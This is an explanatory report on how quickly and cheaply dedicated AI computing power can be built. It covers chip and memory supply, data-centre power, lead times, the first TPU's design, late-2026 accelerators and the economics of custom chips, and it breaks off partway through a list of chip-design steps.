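# How fast and at what cost dedicated AI computing power can be built

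## What has to happen before money becomes AI computing power

AI computing power is the capacity of machines to do the arithmetic that trains and runs AI models. The relevant machines are accelerators, chips built to do the arithmetic of neural networks much faster or more cheaply than a general processor. The American company Nvidia sells most of them, as graphics processing units (GPUs). Google designs its own, the tensor processing unit (TPU), and Amazon has a line called Trainium. AI developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent the rest from cloud companies, which keep the chips in data centres. The largest data centres now draw about as much electricity as a mid-sized city.

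*Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (Epoch AI, 2026) estimates that the world's stock of AI computing power roughly tripled during 2025. Epoch AI is a research group that uses company accounts, permits and satellite images to count chips and data centres. In late November 2026, the 96 large sites in its database had 15.1 gigawatts of power capacity for computing equipment, and it thinks the database covers a little under half of the world's working total.

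Despite that growth, even a very large reward would not make total computing power jump immediately. Factories first have to make the machines, crews have to put up the buildings, and power lines have to reach them. Some of these steps are much slower than others.

### One dollar, from order to working cluster

About 68 cents of every dollar that a cloud company spends on a new AI data centre buys servers and the network that joins them, at the $38 billion per gigawatt of computing equipment that Epoch AI now assumes. The other 32 cents pays for the building, the land and the utility works.

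A design team must first draw the chip's circuits, check them and send the design to a fab, a factory that makes chips on silicon wafers. An order for more of an existing chip skips this step, though the buyer still helps to pay for it. Nvidia's B200, an accelerator of the company's Blackwell generation, reportedly sells for $30,000 to $40,000. Epoch AI's *NVIDIA's B200 costs around $6,400 to produce, with memory accounting for half* estimates that making one costs about $6,400, or 16% to 21% of the price. The rest covers design, software and profit. So a buyer who offers double for a B200 is mostly offering the extra money to Nvidia, and whether any of it reaches a factory depends on how Nvidia and its suppliers use it.

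A chip begins as a wafer, a thin disc of silicon on which the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC forms the logic, the circuits that do the arithmetic. The two pieces of logic in a B200 cost about $900. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the high-bandwidth memory (HBM) that sits beside the logic and supplies it with data. Memory is the largest cost, at $2,900 per chip. TSMC then joins the logic and memory on one base for another $1,100, a step called advanced packaging. TSMC's version is called CoWoS. Packaging failures add roughly $1,000 to the cost of each good chip, because the logic and memory in a failed package can't be recovered.

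These steps take time even when nothing is scarce. Epoch AI assumes that a finished wafer leaves the fab about ten weeks before the accelerator ships, and that packaging starts about eight weeks before it ships. The ten weeks don't include the time it takes to make the wafer.

Server makers then mount the accelerators alongside ordinary processors and networking equipment, and stack the servers in racks. One standard Nvidia rack holds 72 GPUs and draws over 100 kilowatts, around ten times as much as a rack in a data centre without AI, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*. Fans and air conditioning cannot remove that much heat from so small a space, so the building needs liquid cooling. Many empty server halls therefore cannot quickly substitute for a new building. The site also needs electricity, from the grid or its own power plant.

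Installation is the last step. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), CoreWeave, a cloud company, once reported taking about three months from receiving hardware to first earning income from it, and had cut this to "within weeks" by late 2025. When sales are growing fast, this delay can leave many of the chips sold not yet working. Manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents (defined next) by the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimates that about 16 million of those were working if installation takes one quarter, or 12 million if it takes two.

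### The units, and what 1.9 gigawatts buys

One FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, and FLOP/s is the number of such operations per second. The usual yardstick is the H100, a 2022 Nvidia accelerator with a peak speed of 1,979 teraFLOP/s (trillions of operations per second) for numbers stored in eight bits. Nvidia's specification lists twice that speed, 3,958 teraFLOP/s, which is only reachable with "sparsity", a way of skipping part of the arithmetic. Most large training runs do not use sparsity.

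An H100-equivalent is the peak computing speed of one H100, whichever chip supplies it. Google's TPUv7 can do about 2.3 times as many operations per second as an H100, so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* calls the measure an imperfect proxy because it is based on specifications on paper. Real work never reaches the peak, and the share it does reach, called utilisation, depends on things the unit doesn't measure, such as how fast the memory can deliver data.

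Electricity is the other common measure of size, and it causes more confusion. An H100 draws up to 700 watts. Including its share of the rest of the server brings that to 1,275 watts, and switches and other shared equipment raise it by a factor of 1.14, to about 1,450 watts. This is IT power, the electricity for the computers alone. Cooling, lighting and electrical losses add another 20 to 40%, which brings the total, called facility power, to between 1,740 and 2,030 watts per chip. If a company announces "one gigawatt" without saying whether it means IT power or facility power, the two readings can differ by up to 40%.

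OpenAI has disclosed that it had 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. To turn this into computing power, one needs to know which chips the electricity feeds:

- A megawatt of IT power runs about 690 H100s.
- A megawatt of newer Blackwell chips is worth about 1,210 H100-equivalents, because each chip draws 2,090 watts but does 2.53 times the work.
- Epoch AI puts OpenAI's mix at roughly three chips of the H100's generation for every two Blackwells, which comes to about 945 H100-equivalents per megawatt.

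Multiplying 945 by 1,900 megawatts gives 1.8 million. Epoch AI's full model, which also includes some older chips and allows for error in each input, gives 1.74 million, with a 90% range of 1.25 to 2.19 million. The biggest uncertainty is whether OpenAI meant IT power. If it meant facility power, the total drops to just over 1 million. Epoch AI gives that reading only a 10% chance, and a separate estimate based on OpenAI's $16.3 billion cloud bill gives 1.64 million, so about 1.7 million looks sound.

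The same calculation does not work for other companies' sites. Amazon's campus for Anthropic at New Carlisle, Indiana, had 1,037 megawatts of IT power in late November 2026, the most of any site in Epoch AI's database, and 818,000 H100-equivalents. Stargate Abilene, the Texas campus that Oracle runs for OpenAI, had 824 megawatts and 1,019,000 H100-equivalents. Abilene gets more computing power from less electricity because its chips are more efficient.

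### Lead time and the critical path

Lead time is the time from a firm commitment to a usable result, and it depends heavily on the starting point chosen. Elon Musk's company xAI, now part of SpaceX, reportedly built its Colossus 1 data centre in Memphis in 122 days, after being told to expect two years. That figure covers construction, and the H100 chip was already on the market when construction began.

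Many steps in a project run at the same time, so the whole project takes less time than the sum of its lead times. The earliest possible finish depends on the critical path, which *Ten Best Practices*, a scheduling guide from the US Government Accountability Office, defines as "the path of longest duration through the sequence of activities". Steps off this path have some float, or slack, which is the amount of time they can slip without delaying the project.

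At a hypothetical campus, the owner orders servers, starts the building and applies for power on the same day. Installation can begin only when the servers, building and power are all ready.

| Step | Months, with grid power | Months, with on-site gas plant |
|---|---|---|
| Servers | 10 | 10 |
| Building | 18 | 18 |
| Power | 30 | 15 |
| Installation, after all three | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 32 | 20 |

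With grid power, construction of the building could take a year longer without delaying the opening, so paying to halve the construction time would still leave the opening at month 32. With a gas plant on site, the building is the slowest step, but cutting construction from 18 months to 9 shortens the total only from 20 months to 17, because the project then has to wait for the gas plant. Extra money shortens a project only when it speeds up a step on the critical path, and only until another step becomes the longest.

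The Abilene data centre started on gas generators at the site, with a larger grid connection to follow. At least three of the seven American sites in OpenAI's Stargate programme will use on-site gas to avoid waiting for a grid connection. Epoch AI expects the choices made at these sites to save time and raise costs.

Chipmaking works the same way. TSMC can make logic chips while the memory firms make HBM, but packaging cannot start until both have arrived. A buyer who secures twice as many logic wafers but no extra memory is left with unfinished chips.

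### Redirecting, reordering and building anew

"Getting more computing power" can mean three very different things, and arguments about speed often slide from one to another.

The quickest way to get AI computing power is to redirect machines that are already running. In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1 from SpaceX, whose own AI lab had been using it. The site holds about 280,000 H100-equivalents, nearly a quarter of the computing power Anthropic had at the end of 2025, as estimated in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). The contract was a big gain for Anthropic but did not change the world's total.

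Buying more of an existing chip adds to total AI computing power, but the order has to wait for room at existing factories, and the scarcest component limits how many chips they can make. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) reports that packaging was the limit in late 2024 and early 2025, followed by memory, which Epoch expected in May 2026 to stay scarce through 2027. Logic was easier to get. The four largest American designers of AI chips used only about 11% of the world's most advanced logic wafers in 2024 and 2025, so they could get more by outbidding the makers of phone and PC chips. Buying more AI chips therefore partly redirects existing factory capacity.

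C.C. Wei, TSMC's chief executive, said in 2026 that a new chip factory takes two to three years to build and another one to two to ramp up, with "no shortcuts", according to SemiWiki. Wei had some reason to make the job sound hard, because questions about Elon Musk's proposed Terafab had come up on the same call, but few people are better placed to know. That total of three to five years is already longer than the "year or two" in which a big reward is supposed to work.

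A single company's growth can mislead in the same way. OpenAI's computing power grew about 17-fold in the two years to the end of 2025, but even then the company used only 10 to 15% of the world's working supply. It had plenty of room to grow by taking a larger share of what the industry was making anyway, which the world as a whole cannot do.

### Why the speed matters, and the claim to test

Forecasters care how quickly money can become computing power because computing power sets much of the pace of AI. Epoch AI calls its growth "the key physical trend driving frontier AI progress". More computing power lets a developer train larger models, run more experiments and serve more users. A laboratory with a million H100-equivalents could carry out dozens of training runs at once, each on the scale of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. Developers also improve their methods on the machines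 they have, so capability doesn't depend only on the number of chips. But if the world's supply of AI computing power could multiply within months, capability might jump soon after, and governments and safety researchers would have very little time to react.

A slow build-up gives more warning, which outsiders can verify. Gigawatt sites are very hard to hide because they employ thousands of construction workers and need rows of cooling equipment that show up in satellite pictures. Redirecting existing computing power is the worrying exception because it can happen without any new construction visible by satellite, as it did when Colossus 1 changed hands.

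The claim, then, is that a large enough reward would multiply the world's AI computing power within a year or two. It has to mean more than the tripling that already happened in 2025, or it says nothing about the reward. And it needs five premises to hold together:

1. A suitable chip already exists.
2. Factories can make many more of it.
3. Builders can find sites and power for the new machines.
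4. Somebody commits the money.
5. The parts work as one system once they are in place.

The last is easy to overlook. In early 2025, cloud companies had already received and paid for many servers with Nvidia's new GB200 chips, but overheating racks reportedly delayed their use for months.

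## What makes a chip dedicated to neural networks, and what that gains

The claim holds only if a suitable chip already exists. Any processor can run a neural network, even the one in a cheap laptop, but processors differ in how much of their silicon does the arithmetic that networks need and how much supports other kinds of programs.

A central processing unit (CPU), the general processor in laptops and servers, works on one or a few numbers at a time and has a lot of extra circuitry so that it can run almost any program well. A graphics processing unit (GPU) has thousands of small arithmetic units that apply the same operation to many numbers at once, which suited its original purpose, drawing images. An application-specific integrated circuit (ASIC), such as Google's TPU for neural networks, has circuits designed for one kind of task. *An in-depth look at Google's first Tensor Processing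 Unit (TPU)* (Sato and Young, 2017) compares the CPU, GPU and TPU to printing a document by the character, by the line and by the page.

Engineers can also use a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose circuits can be rearranged after it leaves the factory. Google's project began with FPGAs but dropped them because they could not compete with the GPUs of the time, according to *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit* (Jouppi, Young and colleagues, 2017), which described the first TPU. Microsoft did put FPGAs in its data centres, in a system called Catapult. Each FPGA had 3,926 multipliers running at 200 MHz (200 million clock ticks a second), while the TPU had 65,536 running at 700 MHz. The TPU could therefore do 58 times as many multiplications per second, using 40 watts instead of 25, though its multipliers handled only 8-bit numbers and Catapult's handled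 18-bit ones.

### Why one operation dominates

An artificial neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, a number set during training. It adds up the products and passes the total through a simple function, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 neurons therefore needs a million multiplications and about a million additions, but only 1,000 uses of the simple function.

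For a whole layer, this is a matrix multiplication. If *X* holds the inputs for a batch of *B* examples, one per row, and *W* holds the weights, the layer computes *f*(*XW*). With *n* inputs and *m* neurons, that takes *B* × *n* × *m* multiply-adds. A chip that multiplies matrices very fast can speed up almost any network, including those invented after the chip was designed.

The sequence of steps is also known in advance, so the chip doesn't need the circuitry that CPUs use to predict what a program will do next. It can also use less precise numbers. Engineers can often convert a trained network's weights to 8-bit whole numbers, which have only 256 possible values, without hurting its answers much. According to Jouppi and colleagues, multiplying 8-bit whole numbers takes up to six times less energy and chip area than multiplying 16-bit floating-point numbers (the computer's version of scientific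 notation), and adding them takes 13 times less energy and 38 times less area.

### Inside the first TPU

In 2015, Google started using the TPU in its data centres, 15 months after the project began. It came on a card that plugged into an ordinary server, which sent it instructions. The chip did only inference, which means running a network that has already been trained.

At its centre is a grid of 256 by 256 units, each of which can multiply two 8-bit numbers and add the result to a running total. A layer passes through the chip like this:

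1. The server copies the input data into a 24-megabyte buffer on the chip.
2. The chip loads a block of 65,536 weights from a separate 8-gigabyte memory, one weight for each unit in the grid. The weights then stay where they are.
3. Inputs enter at the left edge and move one unit to the right at each tick of the clock. Each unit multiplies the passing input by its own weight, adds the product to the total arriving from above, and hands the new total down.
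4. Finished totals come out at the bottom. The chip combines them with totals from other blocks if the layer is too big for one, applies the simple function, and puts the results back in the buffer for the next layer.

In a column of two units holding the weights 2 and 3, with inputs 4 and 5, the upper unit computes 2 × 4 = 8 and passes it down. The lower unit computes 3 × 5 = 15, adds the 8, and outputs 23.

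Engineers call this a systolic array, because data moves through it in pulses, like blood pumped by the heart. It saves energy because the chip reads an input once and uses it in 256 places, and reading a large memory takes far more energy than the arithmetic does. The grid takes up about a quarter of the chip and the buffer nearly a third. Control circuitry, which is much larger in a CPU or GPU, takes up 2%.

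At peak speed, each of the grid's 256 × 256 = 65,536 units does one multiply-add per tick. At 700 million ticks a second, that is 45.9 trillion multiply-adds per second, or 92 trillion operations per second if you count the multiplication and the addition separately. These aren't strictly FLOP, because the numbers are whole. An H100 does about 21 times as many operations per second on numbers of the same width.

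### When the grid sits idle

The real speed was usually much lower than 92 trillion because the separate memory that held the weights delivered only 34 gigabytes per second. An 8-bit weight takes one byte, so loading a block of 65,536 weights took 1.9 millionths of a second, or about 1,350 ticks.

In a plain layer, the grid spends one tick per example on each block of weights. A batch of 200 examples takes 200 ticks, but the next block takes 1,350 ticks to arrive. So the grid can reach at most 200/1,350 of its peak, about 15%. To stay busy all the time, it would have to use each weight 1,350 times per load.

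Jouppi and colleagues measured six networks that Google was then running. MLPs, which are made of plain layers, made up 61% of the TPUs' work. LSTMs, a design for sequences such as speech and text, made up 29%, and CNNs, mostly for images, made up 5%. A CNN applies the same weights at many positions in an image, so it uses each weight many more times than the other two types do. The ceilings below come from the calculation above.

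| Network | Uses of each weight per load | Ceiling, trillion operations/s | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP0 | 200 | 13.6 | 12.3 |
| MLP1 | 168 | 11.4 | 9.7 |
| LSTM0 | 64 | 4.4 | 3.7 |
| LSTM1 | 96 | 6.5 | 2.8 |
| CNN0 | 2,888 | 92 | 86.0 |
| CNN1 | 1,750 | 92 | 14.1 |

The simple calculation works well for four of the six. LSTM1 falls short partly because its 600 by 600 matrices each need nine blocks, which have room for 768 by 768 weights, so 39% of the places are empty. CNN1 has a good average, but four of its layers use each weight only 32 times, and the grid spends about 35% of its time waiting for weights.

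Useful work averaged 23% of the peak across the six networks. The average falls to roughly 12% when weighted by how much Google ran each type, assuming that each type's use was split equally between its two networks.

Larger batches would have produced more answers per second, but users would have waited longer for each one. The developers of MLP0 required nearly every answer within 7 milliseconds. Batches of 250 gave 280,000 answers per second but took 10 milliseconds, so Google ran batches of 200 and got 225,000 answers per second.

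Faster memory would have helped the chip more than extra arithmetic capacity, most of which would have gone unused. The engineers modelled a version with the type of memory that GPUs already used, which was over five times as fast, and found that it would roughly triple performance for about 10 more watts. In the same modelling, speeding up the clock by half made little difference, and enlarging the grid to 512 by 512 units slightly reduced performance.

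### Google's comparison and its weak points

Jouppi and colleagues used two chips for comparison, an Intel Haswell CPU and Nvidia's K80 GPU, both of which Google was using in its data centres in 2015. The K80 card holds two chips, and the figures here are for one.

| | Haswell CPU | K80 GPU | TPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip area, mm² | 662 | 561 | under 331 |
| Peak, trillion operations/s | 2.6 (8-bit) | 2.8 (floating-point) | 92 (8-bit) |
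| Memory speed, GB/s | 51 | 160 | 34 |
| Measured power when busy, watts | 145 | 98 | 40 |

On the six networks, the TPU was on average 14.5 times as fast as the CPU if each network counts equally, and 29 times as fast if they are weighted by Google's actual mix of work. The GPU was only 1.1 to 1.9 times as fast as the CPU, because it too needed large batches to perform well and the response-time limits ruled them out. The paper therefore describes the TPU as 15 to 30 times faster than either. On individual networks, the TPU ranged from 71 times the CPU's speed on CNN1 to 1.2 times on LSTM1, where it only matched the GPU.

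The other headline figure, 30 to 80 times better performance per watt, counts only the power that the accelerators add to a server. With the server's own power included, the TPU's advantage was 17 to 34 times over the CPU and 14 to 16 times over the GPU. These smaller figures apply to somebody buying whole new machines. The larger ones made sense for Google because it was adding cards to servers it already had. Google would not publish prices, and used power as a stand-in for total cost of ownership (the purchase price plus power, cooling, space and upkeep over a machine's life).

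All but one of the paper's authors had worked on the TPU, and critics could fairly say that the K80 was an old, weak chip to compare it with. The K80 had no fast 8-bit arithmetic. Nvidia already had a newer design, Maxwell, but it lacked the error protection that Google required. The P40, a GPU that came out after the TPU, could do 47 trillion 8-bit operations per second at a rated 250 watts. In peak operations per watt of rated power, the TPU beats the K80 by a factor of about 66 but the P40 by only about 6.5. Jouppi and colleagues reply that the P40 wasn't available in early 2015, and that nobody knew how much of its peak speed it would reach within the response-time limits. The P40 also used a more advanced manufacturing process than the TPU.

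The flaw in the CPU comparison is harder to excuse, because Google ran the CPU in floating-point arithmetic even though it could also do 8-bit arithmetic. When the engineers converted one network to 8-bit arithmetic, it ran about 3.5 times as fast. If all six networks had sped up that much, the TPU's lead over the CPU in performance per watt would have dropped from 41–83 times to 12–24 times.

The paper is good evidence that a dedicated chip was by far the best hardware Google could install in 2015, but much weaker evidence that such a chip will always beat a GPU by a factor of 15. Much of that gap came from 8-bit arithmetic, which Nvidia soon added to its own chips.

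### What training chips had to add

Training demands more of a chip than inference does. The chip repeatedly runs an example through the network, measures the error, then works backwards through the layers and adjusts every weight slightly.

Eight-bit whole numbers are too coarse for those adjustments. If 256 values cover the range from −1 to 1, neighbouring values are about 0.008 apart, and a change of 0.0001 is lost in rounding. Jouppi and colleagues describe a machine from 1995 whose builders found even 16-bit whole numbers insufficient for training and had to use them in pairs, which doubled the training time. Google's second TPU, from 2017, could train because it used a 16-bit floating-point format, which can represent very small numbers. The latest chips do some of the work with 4-bit numbers, but ServeTheHome's *Google’s TPUv8s for Training and Inference at Hot Chips 2026* notes that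 not every step can use them, so a training chip has to handle a mixture of formats.

Training also needs faster memory, because the chip has to store each layer's results until the backward pass and keep rewriting the weights. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) provides this speed. The TPU 8t, Google's 2026 training chip, reads its memory at 6,528 gigabytes per second, 192 times as fast as the first TPU.

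Chips that train large models also need links to each other, because a large model doesn't fit on one chip and the thousands of chips that train it have to combine their weight adjustments at every step. The first TPU could communicate only with its server, at 12.5 gigabytes per second. Google connects 9,600 TPU 8t chips in a three-dimensional grid whose edges wrap around, so that every chip has six direct neighbours. According to *Inside the eighth-generation TPU* (Gupta and Mugazambi, 2026), a further network can join more than 134,000 of these chips. With that many chips, some will always be broken, so switches can cut a failed chip out of the grid and bring in a spare.

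### The chips of late 2026

Google announced two eighth-generation chips in April 2026, the 8t for training and the 8i for inference. Nvidia listed its current GPU, Rubin, as in full production in November 2026. The table shows speeds for 4-bit numbers without sparsity, in petaFLOP/s (thousands of trillions of operations per second). For comparison, it includes the first TPU's 8-bit speed. The last column repeats the earlier calculation of how often a chip must use each weight to stay busy.

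| Chip | Peak, petaFLOP/s | Memory, GB | Memory speed, TB/s | Uses of each weight needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First TPU (2015) | 0.092 | 8 | 0.034 | 1,350 |
| TPU 8t | 12.6 | 216 | 6.5 | 480 |
| TPU 8i | 10.1 | 288 | 8.6 | 290 |
| Nvidia Rubin | 35 | 288 | 19.2 | 460 |

With 8-bit numbers, the format behind the H100-equivalent, one Rubin does 17.5 petaFLOP/s and counts as 8.8 H100s.

The memory limit has eased since 2015, mostly because 4-bit weights take half the space, but it remains. A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and in the simplest arrangement the chip rereads the model's active weights for every token. With a single user, a Rubin would reach about 0.2% of its peak arithmetic speed. Companies raise that share by serving hundreds of users together, but the chip must also keep reading stored results from each user's conversation,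 which it can't share between users. That is why the 8i has less arithmetic capacity than the 8t but faster memory, and three times as much on-chip memory as Google's previous generation.

Amazon is going further in the same direction. In December 2026 it announced the Trainium3SR, which relies on built-in memory to respond quickly (Xie, Ahmad and Chu, 2026, *The Everything Store Now Sells Annapurna Silicon*). Its next main chip, Trainium4, is due in the second half of 2027. The targets are ten times Trainium3's computing speed but only five times its memory speed, according to EconoTimes' *Amazon Says Trainium4 Could Reach 10x Trainium3 Performance in 2027* (2026). If Amazon meets both, Trainium4 will have to use each weight it reads from memory in twice as many calculations as Trainium3 does to run at full speed.

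Two kinds of ASIC, Amazon's Trainium3 and Google's TPUs, now match or beat Nvidia's GB300 on the cost of producing a token, according to *AWS Challenger* (Chen, Shan and Gao, 2026), which draws on tests of real workloads by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis. *Amazon's Trainium3 Beats Nvidia's GB300 on Cost in New Agent Benchmark* (Faisal, 2026) reports the best result, a preview figure of up to 2.28 times the GB300's performance per dollar on coding-agent sessions. However, the GB300 belongs to Nvidia's Blackwell generation, and the test left out the newer Rubin. Nvidia says Rubin produces tokens at a tenth of the cost of the GB200, an earlier Blackwell system, though that figure is for one model.

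Cost per token is also a poor measure of a chip's design. Nvidia sells a B200 for roughly five times what it costs to make, so a company that builds its own chips could get a lower cost per token even with a worse design. Chen and colleagues think Trainium3's low cost per token comes partly from its design, as well as from Amazon's very cheap supply chain.

Outside buyers can get these chips too. Google had nearly 100 TPU customers in November 2026 and had begun placing TPUs in customers' own data centres, according to *Introducing TPU 8tx and TPU 8i Max* (Vahdat, 2026). Amazon plans to start selling Trainium3 to other companies in 2027.

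### Is a modern GPU a dedicated chip?

GPUs and dedicated chips were clearly distinct in 2015 but have since become hard to tell apart. Chen and colleagues describe how Nvidia has added AI hardware to successive generations of its data-centre GPUs since 2017, starting with units that multiply small matrices, and has removed many of the parts that draw graphics.

Rubin's specifications show that the chip is designed for neural networks rather than general use. It does 35,000 trillion operations per second on 4-bit matrices, but only 33 trillion on the 64-bit numbers that many scientific simulations use. That comparison overstates the specialization, because wider numbers need more circuitry, but even 16-bit matrix arithmetic runs about 31 times as fast as ordinary 32-bit arithmetic on the same chip.

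Google's chips have become more flexible over the same period. The first TPU could only run networks that had already been trained, while the current ones can also train them. Google is also previewing support for ordinary PyTorch, the software that many researchers use on GPUs.

A sensible test of whether a chip is dedicated to neural networks is how much of its speed it loses on work other than matrix multiplication. By that test Rubin is a dedicated accelerator, even though the industry doesn't call it an ASIC. The ASIC label also no longer predicts which chip is faster. According to Tom's Hardware, Rubin has roughly three times the raw computing speed per chip of the TPU 8t, which is an ASIC.

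Nvidia still has the more mature software. *Amazon's Trainium Takes a Strike at the Training King* (Chen and Patel, 2026) explains that Trainium was long a poor fit for research, because researchers constantly try new kinds of network and need software that supports all of them. In October 2026, Chen and Patel found Trainium's software much improved but nowhere near as mature as CUDA, Nvidia's programming system.

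Specialising a chip too narrowly is also risky. At a leading chip-design conference in 2016, all nine papers on neural-network accelerators dealt with CNNs, which made up 5% of Google's workload. Most language work has since moved from LSTMs to transformers, the design behind today's chatbots. Google's approach still works because transformers also consist mostly of matrix multiplications.

At least three companies therefore have suitable chips. But large AI models already run on accelerators, so a big reward today can't buy another 15- to 30-fold jump by moving from CPUs to dedicated chips. Google says its eighth-generation TPUs do up to twice as much work per watt as the seventh, which is a more realistic guide to what a new design adds.

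## What a new chip costs to design, how long it takes and when it pays

Doubling the work done per watt is worth a lot to a company that spends billions of dollars a year on computing. But to get its own chip, the company must first pay a one-off design cost, which the industry calls non-recurring engineering cost. After that, it pays only for each chip's silicon, memory and packaging.

### What the one-off cost pays for

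*Moonwalk* (Khazraee, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) modelled the one-off cost of several kinds of chip at late-2016 prices. That cost includes paying staff to design the circuits, test them and write the software around them. It also includes expensive design software and licences for other firms' ready-made circuits, such as the link between the chip and its server. Masks, the patterned plates through which a fab projects light onto a wafer, add to the cost, and each layer of the chip needs its own.

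Chipmakers name each generation of manufacturing process after a length in nanometres (nm), and a smaller number means a newer process that fits more circuitry into the same area. The table shows the cost, in millions of dollars, of a neural-network chip on an old process and on the newest one in the study. The breakdown is calculated from the paper's prices and staff times, and the resulting totals match the published ones almost exactly.

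| | 40 nm | 16 nm |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | 0.81 | 1.01 |
| Design software | 0.40 | 0.71 |
| Licensed designs | 0.65 | 1.05 |
| Masks | 1.25 | 5.70 |
| Package and circuit board | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Total | 3.26 | 8.62 |

The masks account for most of the difference. On 250 nm, a process from the 1990s, a full set cost only $65,000, and the total one-off cost of a simple Bitcoin-mining chip was $561,000. Software is also expensive. The engineers who lay out the circuits cost about $13,000 a month each, including overheads, while the software licence for each of them cost $20,000.

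These totals are far too low for a modern accelerator. The model includes about 70 person-months of work because the chip consists of one small block copied many times. *In-Data Center Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit*, a 2017 talk by Jouppi, Young and colleagues about a chip that took over a year, has 76 authors. Manufacturing has also advanced. OpenAI's first chip, Jalapeño, uses TSMC's 3 nm process, according to TechInsights' *OpenAI Jalapeño*. Companies rarely publish what such a design costs.

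### How many chips it takes to break even

A custom chip pays for itself when the savings from using it add up to the one-off cost:

break-even volume = one-off cost ÷ (total cost of ownership of the bought chip − total cost of ownership of the custom chip)

A comparison of the costs of owning custom and bought chips has to cover the same amount of work. If a custom chip does only half as much work as the bought chip it replaces, the comparison is between two custom chips and one bought chip.

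As an example with invented figures, suppose a company spends $500 million designing a chip that does the same work as an accelerator it could buy. The accelerator costs $35,000 to buy and $15,000 to run over its life, including power, cooling, space and upkeep, for a total of $50,000. The custom chip costs $20,000 to make and the same $15,000 to run, for a total of $35,000. Each custom chip therefore saves $15,000, and the company recovers the design cost after $500 million ÷ $15,000, or about 33,000 chips.

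Suppose the company installs 10,000 chips a month and replaces the design after 20 months. If the chip arrives late, the company has to buy accelerators to fill the gap, and each month of delay costs it 10,000 × $15,000 = $150 million in lost savings. The accelerator seller may also release a better chip in the meantime. The last two rows assume that this new chip does the same work for a total of $40,000, which cuts the saving per chip to $5,000.

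| Case | Custom chips installed | Saving per chip | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| On time | 200,000 | $15,000 | $2.5 billion |
| 6 months late | 140,000 | $15,000 | $1.6 billion |
| 6 months late, rival improves | 140,000 | $5,000 | $0.2 billion |
| 12 months late, rival improves | 80,000 | $5,000 | −$0.1 billion |

A six-month delay costs more than the entire design, even if the rival makes no progress in that time. So a company at this scale should be willing to pay extra to save time, and most of the risk in a custom chip comes from its schedule.

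### The two-for-two rule

*ASIC Clouds* (Magaki, Khazraee and colleagues, 2016) proposes a rule of thumb for when to build a data centre around custom chips. Doing so is likely to save money if the yearly cost of running the computation on existing machines is at least twice the one-off development cost, and the custom chips at least halve the cost of each unit of work.

The rule follows from algebra. If the computation costs *C* a year, the one-off cost is *N*, and the new chips cut the cost per unit of work by a factor of *s*, the company breaks even after one year when *C* = *C*/*s* + *N*. With *r* = *C*/*N*, this becomes *s* = *r*/(*r* − 1). The chips must therefore cut the cost per unit of work by a factor of 11 if *r* is 1.1, 2 if *r* is 2, 1.5 if *r* is 3, and 1.11 if *r* is 10.

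Khazraee and colleagues give the example of YouTube spending $30 million a year on converting videos, when a chip for the job would cost $10 million to design. Yearly spending is three times the design cost (*r* = 3), so the chip would pay for itself within a year if it cut costs by a third. The rule is strict, since most chips work for longer than a year, but it is too lenient in ignoring the years of design work, when the company saves nothing.

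For the largest AI companies, a chip needs only modest savings to recover its one-off design cost. Suppose a chip cost $1 billion to design and could take over a quarter of the work behind OpenAI's $16.3 billion cloud bill. That work costs about $4.1 billion, so *r* is about 4.1, and the chip would have to be only 1.3 times as cheap to use to break even. A participant in Semiconductor Engineering's *Bespoke Silicon Redefines Custom ASICs* similarly said that 1% of Google's costs comes to hundreds of millions of dollars, enough to pay for many design teams.

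The two studies also compared their custom neural-network chip with a GPU. Magaki and colleagues found that the custom chip cost about 1/200 as much per unit of work, and Khazraee and colleagues found about 1/400. These results are much less useful than their other findings because both studies used Nvidia's K20X, which Nvidia made before it added matrix hardware to its GPUs. The gain over a current GPU should be far smaller.

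*Moonwalk* predicted that accelerators would use old silicon, because in its model cheap older processes were best for all but the largest workloads. A 40 nm neural-network chip was the best choice for workloads costing between $3 million and $326 million. Averaged across the study's four applications, 16 nm became the best choice only when the workload cost about $6.4 billion. AI spending has since grown so much that the newest processes are usually the best choice. Older factories would also be a poor fallback in a rush to build computing power, because the 40 nm chip in the model needed about seven times as much electricity per operation as the 16 nm one.

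### What a custom design can and can't save

A company that designs its own accelerator mainly designs the logic, and logic is a small part of what an accelerator costs to make. Epoch AI estimated how spending on components for the AI chips of Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon divided up at the start of 2024 and the end of 2025:

| Component | Early 2024 | Late 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Memory (HBM) | 52% | 63% |
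| Logic | 14% | 13% |
| Advanced packaging | 19% | 15% |
| Other parts | 15% | 10% |

Total spending on these components rose from about $22 billion in 2024 to $52 billion in 2025, and memory accounted for some $20 billion of the increase. The shares are uncertain, but if only the memory estimate is off, memory's share rose from 48–56% at the start to 60–67% at the end. The two ranges overlap only under the worst-case combination of errors in all four components.

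Even if the logic were free, components would cost only about 13% less. A design that did the same job as Nvidia's B200 with half as much logic would save $450 per chip. Buying the B200 at cost instead of at Nvidia's price would save at least $23,600, over fifty times as much.

Most of the saving from a custom chip thus comes from not paying Nvidia's markup. The company developing the chip doesn't keep all of that markup, because it has to pay for design and software, and usually a partner's profit as well. It still has to buy the memory too. Jalapeño carries 216 gigabytes of HBM4, the newest type, according to Tom's Hardware's *Hot Chips 2026*. That is three quarters as much as Nvidia puts in a Rubin.

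Avoiding the markup makes computing power cheaper for one company but doesn't increase the world's supply. While memory is scarce, the 216 gigabytes used in a Jalapeño are unavailable for other accelerators. A custom design increases the supply only if it gets more work out of the same memory or electricity.

### From first ideas to working machines

A new chip goes through these steps, some of which overlap:

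1. In the architecture stage, engineers decide what the chip will compute, how much memory it needs and how its parts will exchange data. They test these choices on simulated workloads.
2. They describe the circuits in a programming language for hardware. This circuit code is known as RTL.
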